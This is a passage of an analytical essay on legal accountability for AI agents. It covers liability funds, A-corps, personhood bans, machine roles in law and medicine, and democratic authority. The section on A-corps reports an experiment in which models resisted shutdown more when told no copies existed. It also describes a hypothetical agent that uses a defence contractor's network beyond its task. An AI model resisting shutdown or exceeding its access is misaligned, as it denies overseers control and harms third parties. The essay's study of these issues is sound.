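For agents that do have an owner, they suggest a "digital peculium". In ancient Rome, a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with. The owner was then liable for the slave's debts only up to the value of the fund. An AI agent could similarly have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do.

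The Roman rule covered only business debts, and an owner who had personally authorised a deal was liable for the full debt. If a slave injured somebody or damaged their property, a different rule applied, and the owner had to pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. The precedent therefore suits an agent that orders too much toner better than one that cancels a patient's urgent operation. The patient also can't check the size of the agent's fund beforehand and decline to deal with it, as people who trade with the agent can.

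### What a small fund does to the owner's incentives

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a £1,000,000 loss. The expected loss is 1% × £1,000,000 = £10,000 a year, which a fully liable owner will take into account. If the owner's liability is limited to a £50,000 fund, their expected cost is only 1% × £50,000 = £500 a year.

Suppose somebody could check the agent's riskiest decisions for £2,000 a year, which would halve the chance of the loss. The check is worth having because it prevents £5,000 of expected harm. A fully liable owner would pay for it, but an owner with a £50,000 fund would save only £250 and would probably not bother. The fund would have to reach £400,000 before the check saved the owner as much as it cost.

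The cap also encourages people to use agents that do more harm than good. An agent that earns £3,000 a year before damages is profitable for an owner who expects to pay £500 of them, even though it costs everyone else an average of £9,500 a year. This is the judgment-proof defendant problem again, except that lawmakers would have created it on purpose. If the agent itself responds to the threat of losing its fund, that threat is also limited to £50,000.

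If insurance for the full £1,000,000 were compulsory, the victim would get the whole sum instead of a twentieth of it. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium would be about £10,000 a year, so nobody would run an agent that earned only £3,000. The owner would also have a reason to spend £2,000 on the check, but only if the insurer could confirm it was being done and lower the premium to £5,000.

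Insuring AI agents is also harder than insuring drivers, because copies can fail together. If 1,000 owners each insure one of these agents and the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and pay them out of the £10 million it collects in premiums. But if all the agents run on the same model, the 1% might be the chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year. The average annual cost is the same, but in a year when they all fail, the insurer owes £1 billion, or a hundred years' worth of premiums. It would need large reserves or outside backing, which would make the insurance more expensive. A legislature should find out whether insurers will sell this cover before making it compulsory.

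### Deciding which copies count as one defendant

Before a court can take an agent's fund, it has to know which agent did the damage. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 asking an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out several cheap open-source models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these agents has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others acknowledges approving the use of that network.

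Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. *Thin identity* means linking an action to the human behind it, so that a court can consider whether that person was careless. *Thick identity* means finding the group of AI systems that share a goal and will respond together if a penalty interferes with it. The law needs thick identity only to influence these systems directly when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm.

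Thick identity is difficult because the copies may or may not care about each other. They may start out identical and then receive different instructions, and an agent can gradually change its model, instructions and memory until nothing of the original is left. Researchers also cannot simply read a model's goals from its internals. In one experiment that Arbel and colleagues describe, models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when told that no other copy existed. This suggests some models treat the survival of their copies as a partial substitute for their own, but such evidence would be a poor basis for a court to decide who owes what.

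Their solution is to avoid the question by creating a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. If the hospital set one up for its scheduling agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. The hospital registers the A-corp, discloses that it is the owner and puts money into it. Any change of ownership also goes on the public record.
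2. The hospital gives a managing agent a secret digital key. The agent can use it to sign contracts or spend money, and anybody can check the signature against the public register.
3. The managing agent gives other agents limited permissions, called tokens. One copy might be allowed to read the theatre diary, and another to spend up to £100 on text messages to patients.
4. A bank or supplier that receives an instruction checks that the token is genuine and covers what the agent is trying to do.
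5. Every action under one of these tokens legally counts as the A-corp's own. The A-corp cannot argue that a copy went beyond its job, because the law does not recognise the copy as a separate party.
6. If something goes wrong, the victim sues the A-corp. Investigators can trace the token back to the key and then to the hospital.

Copies therefore belong to the same defendant if they act under the same A-corp's authority. A thousand copies of one model, each at a different hospital, could belong to a thousand different A-corps, and three models made by rival companies could all belong to the same A-corp.

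Arbel and colleagues expect these legal boundaries to match the agents' goals over time. For example, one copy of a model might have to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another has to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy controls the A-corp's money, it has a good reason not to give the Copenhagen copy full access. It might let the other copy compare taxi fares, and grant it more authority only once it has proved trustworthy. A-corps that share their keys carelessly will waste money and go out of business, and those that survive should act more like a single agent with a consistent aim.

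This is plausible, but an A-corp's aim can be consistent and still harmful. A well-organised fraud, for example, may last longer than a badly organised charity. The process also works only if some A-corps fail, and other people may be hurt before a badly run one collapses.

The bigger weakness is that an agent leaves a signature only if it uses its key or token. Arbel and colleagues say that without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. That works well for contracts, since a supplier can insist on a signature before delivering anything. But an agent that breaks into a network has no reason to sign, and somebody hit by a driverless car had no chance to ask for its credentials. Because voluntary registration would miss such cases, Arbel and colleagues want the law to require A-corps for agents that take significant actions. Businesses would have to check agents' credentials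 or face penalties, which might include sharing liability for any harm. These rules would make it hard for an unregistered agent to buy computing power or open a bank account. But if one still broke into a network, investigators would have to find whoever was running it.

They would also give the owners of A-corps limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to use them. A court could still hold an owner liable for putting in too little money, mixing the A-corp's money with their own, or ordering the wrongdoing. But victims can't always rely on this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had hit a pedestrian. The owner had divided his taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum legally required insurance. The state's highest court held that inadequate insurance alone didn't make him personally liable, and said that any change was up to the legislature.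 An owner could divide AI agents among companies far more easily than taxis. If a legislature wants A-corps to pay for the harm they do, it should set capital or insurance requirements at the start, based on how much damage the agents could do.

### States that forbid AI personhood

At least three American states have ruled out making AI systems legal persons. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota changed its legal definition of a person in 2023 to exclude the same kinds of things. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from recognising personhood in AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water, among other things.

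These laws were mainly a response to campaigns asking governments to recognise the rights of rivers and lakes, including Utah's Great Salt Lake. Legislators wanted to reserve personhood for human beings and their organisations. So the laws are weak evidence that anyone in those states had weighed the case for suing an AI agent.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid them to own property, marry or manage a company. The people who own or use an AI system would be responsible for any harm it caused, and developers could be liable for defects. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, said he was worried that an AI "spouse" could gain the power to make somebody's financial or medical decisions. The bill went to the House Technology and Innovation Committee. Legislators in Missouri have proposed a similar measure.

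Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared that owners would use a machine's personhood to protect their own money, and a ban of this kind prevents that. It doesn't help the victim of an agent whose owner is dead or unknown, because she still has nobody to sue. A legislature could help her with a compensation fund without changing the machine's legal status.

Not every ban would prevent something like an A-corp, since the legal person is a company and the AI only runs it. Arbel and colleagues cite the law professor Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2015 that existing American company law might already let software control a company. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise organisations whose members govern them partly through computer code. Ohio's bill would prevent this kind of arrangement by barring AI systems from management. In a state that bans only AI personhood, somebody could still set up a company,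 put £1,000 into it and leave an AI agent in charge.

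## Roles already opened or closed to machines

Company law in many places reserves board seats for human beings, which could restrict even an AI agent left in charge of a company. Legislators, regulators and professional bodies have mostly set such limits one role at a time, and only some did so because of accountability. A rule that exists because machines make too many mistakes becomes harder to justify as they make fewer, but a rule based on accountability could still be justified even if the machine were nearly perfect.

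### Company directors

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires the same of management board members, who must also have full legal capacity. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only one human director per company and allows the others to be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most of these corporate directors, but ministers had still not brought the ban into force ten years later.

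These rules weren't written with AI agents in mind, but the British one is based on accountability. It was meant to give every company at least one individual whom a court could reach. A court can disqualify an unfit director for up to 15 years, which protects the public and may deprive him of his living, but disqualifying one copy of a program would achieve much less.

Two organizations have announced roles for AI systems on their boards, but the human directors still answer for what the boards decide. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, introduced an AI system called Aiden Insight to its board as an observer without a vote. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented a system called SKAI as a voting member. Kazakhstan's company law appears to allow only natural persons on boards, so it is unclear whether SKAI's vote has any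 legal effect.

Delaware's rule also covers only corporations. Its law on limited liability companies, a more flexible kind of business, does not require a human manager, so scholars looking for a way to let software run a company usually start there.

### Authors and inventors

Scientific publishing has the clearest example of a role closed to machines because of accountability. After several papers listed ChatGPT as an author, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, stated in February 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It added that they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) adopted a similar rule that May. The ICMJE already required every author to have contributed substantially, helped to write or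 revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for the work.

A machine can still do much of the writing, but the human authors must disclose how they used it and answer for any errors it introduced. Journals therefore apply the weaker rule, that somebody must answer for the result, to the work of writing. They apply the stronger rule only to authorship credit.

Human authors often can't vouch for a whole paper either. A statistician on a team of 40 may not know whether the laboratory work was sound. ICMJE asks each author to agree to help get questions about any part of the paper investigated and resolved. That promise is modest, but a journal can hold the statistician to it years later, and her university can discipline her if she breaks it.

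The roles open to machines have hardly changed. In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference required papers to have an AI system as first author, but this was an experiment outside the ordinary journals.

Courts in the United States and Britain refused to let Stephen Thaler name his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on patent applications, because they read the patent statutes as requiring a human inventor. The rulings did not depend on whether anyone could hold DABUS accountable.

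### Drivers

California let driverless taxis carry paying passengers before it had worked out who should get their traffic tickets. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, a law called AB 1777 has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the company's permit.

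The notice carries no fine, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly trouble a company with a large fleet. The department can impose a much stronger sanction by restricting or suspending the company's permit. It used that power against Cruise, which General Motors owned. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what its cars could safely do. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

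The department removed the whole fleet at once. It needed to know whether the cars were safe and whether it could trust the company that ran them, but nobody had to decide whether the taxi deserved blame.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and able to meet its obligations. If nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

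The human in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. She becomes responsible again if the car signals her to take over and gives her enough time to do so. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, had no such protection, although her inattention would have counted against her under many rules.

The Act allows the government to fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, and it makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information. Inspectors can also investigate the causes of crashes without assigning blame. A bereaved family may therefore get an explanation and compensation without anyone being convicted of dangerous driving. Parliament accepted the loss of such convictions in return for cars that must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of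 2027, with smaller trials of driverless services before that.

### Prescribers

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe medicine. In October 2025 it agreed to waive this rule for the start-up Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for common conditions such as asthma and high blood pressure. The system may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs.

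The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed by all three parties, reduces human review in stages. Physicians check prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review only 5–10% each month. The state later tightened the first stage by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions separately before moving on.

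The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, asked who would be liable if a refill caused harm.

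The arrangements for compensation are fairly clear. The agreement leaves an injured patient free to sue Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic has bought a policy that holds the system to the same standard as a physician. This is much better than self-insurance, because Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and would need the revenue from 250,000 renewals to pay a single $1 million award.

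In the agreement, Utah's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who was only the named prescriber on a renewal and did not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. That promise is hard to reconcile with the state's public statements that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal, that "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order", and that licensing standards are "untouched".

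The waiver is fair to the physician. If Doctronic processes 1,000 renewals a month in the last phase, 900 to 950 of them will carry the name of a physician who may never have read them, and it would be wrong to take away her licence over one of those. But because nobody's licence is at stake, her name protects the patient less than it seems to. The remaining safeguard is the state's power to end the pilot at any time and for any reason, which is a form of selection.

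Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported the board, argued that clinicians stay liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. This argument describes the civil courts better than the licensing system. A patient might still sue the named physician, but under this agreement the licensing division largely holds neither the physician nor the company accountable.

The agreement also exempts the AI system from a duty to give telehealth patients their medical records. Doctronic promised to log every decision for review, but the logs mainly help the state and the company, and a patient who wants to dispute a renewal needs the record too.

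Early results are reassuring but limited. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state after about three months. In its own analyses, Doctronic used a published risk scale to rate the cases where its system and a physician disagreed, and rated them "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. A physician was still approving every prescription at that point, so these results can't show how safe the system is without that approval.

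Utah has since allowed an app to write first prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an app from Nolla Health writes them for eight acne creams and gels. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. This time the company met the licensing board beforehand, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the state has also promised not to enforce various licensing and telehealth rules in two other new pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy.

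### Arbitrators

An arbitrator is a private judge whom both sides of a dispute agree to use instead of a court. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes that the parties can settle on documents alone. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* reports that both parties must agree to use it and that it was trained on more than 1,500 earlier awards.

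Despite its name, it drafts rather than decides. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the process:

1. The parties upload their arguments and evidence, and the association assigns a human arbitrator.
2. The system summarises the case, and each party can correct the summary.
3. The human arbitrator reviews the summary and the corrections, and confirms how the system should structure its legal analysis.
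4. The system writes the analysis and a draft award.
5. The human arbitrator checks the reasoning, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

The second step is good because it lets a party catch a misunderstanding before it affects the result. Courts rarely show people how they have understood a case before deciding it.

Lerner (2026) explains in *Arbitration* that the human arbitrator is responsible for the final award. In the United States and England, however, the parties generally can't sue an arbitrator for getting a case wrong, and courts don't usually set aside an award merely because it contains a mistake. An arbitrator mostly risks losing future appointments. The case for a human arbitrator therefore depends less on sanctions than on someone giving the arguments a proper hearing, and on the parties having agreed to that person.

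So it matters that the human reads the file. The association cites early tests in which the system cut costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%. If the savings come from summarising invoices, little is lost, but if they come from the human skimming the draft award, the parties are getting a machine's decision signed by a person, which a court may not accept. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such overreliance in an award without obvious errors such as invented cases.

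The association plans to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute and to larger claims, but does not yet consider it suitable for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts.

### Managers

The IBM page was about management decisions, and California has now restricted the use of machines in an important kind, the discipline and dismissal of workers. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) explains that employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer cannot use the system's output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

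The worker must also receive a written notice. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result, and it must name someone to contact. This gives the worker a person to ask, which a customer at an airline desk often lacks. The law would help the worker more if it also required that person to have the power to reverse the decision.

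ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) quotes the law's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, as saying that AI systems have been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments" and must remain tools under human control. Accountability was not his main argument. An employer could answer the complaint about errors, but not the demand for control, by showing that its system makes fewer errors than its managers do.

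One weakness of the human check is that a reviewer may corroborate the decision using the same data the system used. Suppose a faulty door sensor records a warehouse worker as absent on three days when she was there, and the system recommends dismissal. The reviewer finds the three absences in the sensor data and corroborates the decision without checking whether the sensor was right. The law also lets him use other evidence, such as witness interviews, and an employer that wants to avoid this mistake should require reviewers to use it.

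The new law restricts less than its nickname suggests. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported that Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, calling it "overly broad". That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work. Under the new law, a machine can still decide who works the night shift. The employer is responsible for the machine's decisions either way, and the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general or local prosecutors can enforce the rules on dismissal.

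### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet, with the task of keeping corruption out of public procurement. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services.

The legal documents did not go as far as the announcement. The president signed individual decrees for 16 human ministers but none for Diella, according to a Bulgarian news report, *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър*. Instead, the 12 September decree appointing Rama also made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and a 15 September decree on the cabinet repeated this.

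Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those provisions, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry without authority and that Diella did not meet the requirements for a minister. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court held that the decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, and did not set general rules that it could review in this way. It also held that the members could not bring a dispute about who holds which powers, because they had not shown that anyone had infringed their own powers.

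The court then described Diella as a platform for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The requirements for ministers therefore did not apply to it. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, disagreed and would have struck the provisions down.

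The government won the case because Diella, though called a minister, is not legally one. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court added that using technology cannot create or transfer a public power, and that the official who holds the power always remains accountable. The court also wants such systems to have a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to be suspended if somebody tampers with the data. It didn't need these remarks to decide the case, so it's uncertain how strictly they will bind the government.

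Parliament therefore has to question Rama about Diella, and it can vote him out. Diella delivered a "speech" to parliament, which angered the opposition, but a speech does not count as an account unless someone can cross-examine the speaker. A company that loses a tender needs a more specific answer than the prime minister can give. On the court's reasoning, that answer should come from the official with legal power over the contract.

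Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) notes that the appointment remains in force after the ruling. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, is suing the government. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she agreed to appear as a website assistant but says nobody asked her about becoming a minister. In December 2025, a court reportedly placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest over alleged tender-rigging. The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates why software cannot keep corruption out of procurement if the people who control it are corrupt.

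### The rules side by side

| Role | Rule now | Main ground | Who answers | Has the line moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company director | Humans only in Delaware corporations and on German management boards; at least one human in Britain | Partly accountability; the rules are older than AI agents | The human directors | Hardly; one AI observer has no vote, and the force of another system's vote is unclear |
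| Author of a scientific paper | Closed under COPE and ICMJE rules | Accountability | The human authors | No, apart from an experimental conference |
| Inventor | Closed in the US and Britain | Wording of the patent statutes | Not at issue | No |
| Driver | Open with a permit in California; opening in Britain | Safety | The company behind the vehicle | Yes, a long way |
| Prescriber | Open in Utah for certain renewals and acne treatments, in limited pilots | Safety and access to care | The company; a named physician, with discipline partly waived | Yes, from renewals to first prescriptions |
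| Arbitrator | The machine drafts and a human decides | Consent, quality and human accountability | The human arbitrator | Partly, with expansion planned |
| Manager | From July 2027, no dismissal or discipline in California by machine alone | Errors, bias and human control | The employer | Yes, towards more restriction |
| Minister | Albania's "minister" is legally a tool | Constitutional powers belong to officials | The prime minister and the competent officials | In name only |

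Machines have advanced furthest in driving and prescribing. In both roles, the state first found a company to hold accountable for the machines, and it could also start on a small scale and monitor the results.

### A new role: deciding housing-benefit claims

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes in Britain pay their rent. Local councils run it. Another benefit has replaced it for most people of working age, but many pensioners and people in supported housing still rely on it. Suppose a council receives 4,000 claims a year and wants an AI agent to decide them.

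**Purposes of sanctions.** Selection means retraining or dismissing a caseworker who keeps making mistakes. If the council wrongly refuses a claim, the tenant can appeal to an independent tribunal and get the money she should have had. Deterrence matters mainly for fraud, since a caseworker could invent a tenant or favour a friend. An employee who can edit an agent's instructions could use it to do the same, so the council should log every change to them. Condemnation is rarely needed unless a tenant loses her home because of a wrongful refusal, when she may want an apology from a person and a public admission that the council was wrong. Most of these purposes can therefore be served without punishing the agent.

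**Whether the agent can explain itself.** Much of the work is arithmetic. Leaving aside deductions for other adults in the household, the basic rule is

weekly benefit = eligible rent − 65% × (income − threshold)

where the threshold depends on the tenant's circumstances, and the deduction is zero if her income is below it. If her rent is £120 and her income is £40 above the threshold, she gets £120 − £26 = £94. Ordinary software can do this sum, and the sum is also the full reason for the result. The tenant can check each number.

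Other questions call for judgement, such as whether two people in the same flat are a couple, or whether a man gave away his savings in order to qualify. The agent's written reasons may leave out what influenced it, so the council should test it on old claims. It could take 1,000 of them, change only the surname and count how many decisions change. It should also run the original claims twice, because some decisions may change even when the claim doesn't. If 40 decisions change with a new surname and 35 change without one, the surname probably isn't the problem, but the agent is too erratic to judge claims.

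**Whether sanctions affect it.** The agent loses nothing when a tenant goes without rent money. The council can lose money, because central government reimburses most housing benefit but pays less if the council's own errors cause too many overpayments. There is no matching penalty for wrongful refusals. If the council tells the agent to protect the council's budget, the agent may learn to refuse doubtful claims, much as the purchasing models bought the wrong toner to save money. The agent's instructions should state the rules on entitlement as commands and leave out the cost to the council. Replacing a bad agent would work, provided the council keeps enough trained caseworkers to take over.

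The council is accountable for the agent's decisions, whatever its contract with the vendor says, and it should name its head of benefits as the person who explains them. A useful precedent is section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make certain benefit decisions for central government if an official is responsible for operating it. That section does not cover councils' housing benefit decisions, so the council needs legal advice before it lets the agent decide anything alone.

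The council should also commit in advance to treating the agent's overpayments like those made by officials. Tenants generally don't have to repay money they received through an official's mistake if they could not reasonably have known about it.

The head of benefits cannot read 4,000 files, so she may not really be able to answer for them. But a caseworker could review the claims that would end in a refusal or a lower award than the tenant asked for. If there were 800 of these, at 20 minutes each, the review would take about 267 hours, roughly a sixth of a working year. The caseworker should see the tenant's documents before the agent's recommendation, and the council should plant a few wrong refusals to see whether she catches them. Approvals need only a sample check, since a mistaken approval doesn't leave anyone unable to pay the rent.

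British data protection law allows machines alone to make many important decisions if people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. It is stricter when a decision uses health information, which could affect the many claims that mention a disability.

Human checks can also burden tenants. In 2024 the Guardian reported that a government algorithm had marked housing-benefit claims as high risk over three years, and about two-thirds of them were legitimate. More than 200,000 people had faced needless investigations. The council should therefore count how often the agent sends honest tenants for extra checks, as well as how often the final decision is wrong.

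There would be no point in making the agent itself liable, because the council is easy to find, cannot move abroad and has more money than any fund it would set up for the agent. Making the agent a separate defendant would only give the council something else to blame.

Given these answers, the council could let the agent do the calculations and, if its lawyers agree, approve straightforward claims. A caseworker should decide every refusal, every reduction and every question of judgement. If the council can't give her the 267 hours, it isn't ready to use the agent for refusals at all.

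## Whether the limits will last

The council's arrangement could look outdated within a few years. A later agent might explain refusals better than the caseworker does, and Parliament could let computers decide councils' benefit claims. But some people think accountability also sets limits that no engineer or legislature can remove, and others expect accountability to keep humans employed however good machines become. Finding the premise most likely to change and asking who could change it helps to test such claims.

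### Whether machines are unanswerable by nature

The word "never" on the IBM page needs an argument. A common one goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can hold something accountable if it has nothing to lose.
2. Machines have nothing to lose.
3. Therefore nobody can ever hold a machine accountable.

The first premise is close to true by definition, at least if being accountable requires that one may face consequences, as Bovens thinks. But the second premise describes today's machines, so the argument supports its conclusion only as long as that description remains true.

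Engineers and legislators could change the second premise. An engineer could build an agent that needs a good record to go on pursuing its goals, and a legislature could give it money of its own to lose, as proposals for AI personhood suggest. The related claim that machines can't explain themselves could also stop being true, since training has already made some models better at reporting which factors affected their decisions.

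A stronger argument is that people make and maintain machines, and so can change what a machine tries to avoid. If an agent tries to avoid losing its registration, whoever controls it may be able to remove that motive. An employer can't do the same to a building inspector who is afraid of losing her job. A penalty aimed at a machine therefore works only as long as the person in control leaves that motive in place.

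Even this limit depends on design, because someone might build a machine that nobody could edit, but then nobody could correct it either. A hospital whose scheduling agent merges patients' files wants to repair the agent quickly, and it would be odd to give up that ability so that a court could punish the agent properly. Institutions have good reasons to keep machines correctable, so machines may continue to have no independent stake in their work.

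Those who, like Vallor and Vierkant, think accountability requires mutual vulnerability would also want the machine to be capable of shame or concern. There is no agreed test for that, so it is hard to justify confidence that machines will never qualify or that they soon will. Bovens's definition doesn't require such feelings, so a company can be accountable under it.

Some limits are conceptual, but they apply to people too. For example, nobody can be their own forum. If a second copy of the scheduling agent reviews the first copy's decisions, it will probably miss many of the same mistakes. A legislature couldn't make the second copy independent by calling it an auditor.

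### Whether a machine could have authority over citizens

Suppose a machine passes every check so far. A town elects it as mayor, it answers questions in the council chamber, and voters can remove it every four years. An argument from democratic theory holds that it would still have no right to govern them:

1. People are equals, so nobody has a natural right to command anybody else.
2. A right to command exists only where equals grant it to one of themselves.
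3. A machine is not one of them.
4. Therefore a machine has no right to command them, even if they can remove it.

Better performance would not answer this. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who writes about the power of algorithms, separates three questions about power: what someone uses it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right one to use it. The machine mayor might set sensible parking charges and follow every procedure, and a citizen could still object that it had no right to set them. She could make the same objection to a stranger who walked into the town hall and began issuing permits, even if the permits were sound.

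Lazar also argues that members of a community must be able to tell whether those with power over them hold it legitimately. The powerful therefore have to explain their decisions, including how they used computer systems to make them. That duty already applies to a human mayor who follows an algorithm's advice. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), Lazar is concerned with power that doesn't require public office, such as that of online platforms whose algorithms shape what people see and whom they can reach. Reserving elected offices for humans does little to limit this kind of power.

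The obvious reply to the argument is that citizens could authorise the machine. If the right to command comes from them, it isn't clear why they may give it only to a fellow citizen. In Britain, a returning officer settles a tied election by drawing lots, and several Pacific island states appoint foreign judges. Neither case is quite like the machine mayor, because drawing lots involves no judgement and a foreign judge is still human. But the judges show that people can grant authority to somebody outside their political community, so the second premise has to mean human equals rather than fellow citizens.

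Its defenders then need to explain why the ruler must be an equal. One answer goes back to Aristotle, who thought citizens should rule and be ruled in turn. A human mayor pays the taxes she raises and lives under her successor's decisions after losing office, but a machine does neither. This is a strong objection to making a machine mayor permanently, because no citizen would get a turn. It is weaker if the machine has to beat human candidates at every election.

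Niko Kolodny's defence of democracy in *The Pecking Order* (2023) may be easier to reconcile with a machine mayor. He thinks democracy matters largely because it keeps people from being subordinate to other people. A machine is not a person, so obeying it might not make anybody inferior. But somebody writes the mayor's instructions, and if a company does, the citizens are subordinate to the people who run it. To avoid this, the citizens would need to choose and be able to remove whoever controls the machine. They would then have more or less elected people who use a machine as a tool, which is close to the Albanian court's description of Diella.

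Engineers can't settle this dispute. Voters and legislators could change the constitution to let machines hold an office, but a citizen who had voted against the change could still ask why a majority may put her under the authority of something that isn't her equal. People could also reject the third premise if they came to believe that some machines had the same moral standing as humans. They would then have to consider giving those machines the vote as well.

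### Dismissing something an institution depends on

Citizens or boards need to be able to revoke whatever they authorise. A threat of dismissal is credible only if the forum would be better off carrying it out.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent causes £400,000 more harm a year than a replacement would. Switching would cost £3 million, mostly from delaying operations while new staff learn the work. A board that looks five years ahead keeps the agent, because switching would prevent only £2 million of harm over that time. The vendor can work this out too, and can let the service get worse until the extra harm reaches £600,000 a year, when five years of it would equal the cost of switching.

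Now suppose the hospital spends £150,000 a year on keeping some trained schedulers and a tested second system, which brings the cost of switching down to £500,000. Dismissal then makes sense once the extra harm exceeds £100,000 a year. The fallback is probably worth having, but a board that is short of money will be tempted to cut it, because it costs money every year and helps only when something goes wrong.

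Institutions can depend on people and companies in the same way. In 2008 governments rescued badly run banks because they feared what the banks' collapse would do to the economy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that whole societies could come to depend on AI in this way, without any machine seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or going on strike, and because they can't run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems produce most of the tax revenue, do the paperwork and staff the police, the government has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue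 and can be less responsive to their citizens.

Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Anyone reviewing those systems might need other AI systems to do it. Elections could continue, and voters could still remove a politician, but her successor would rely on the same AI systems.

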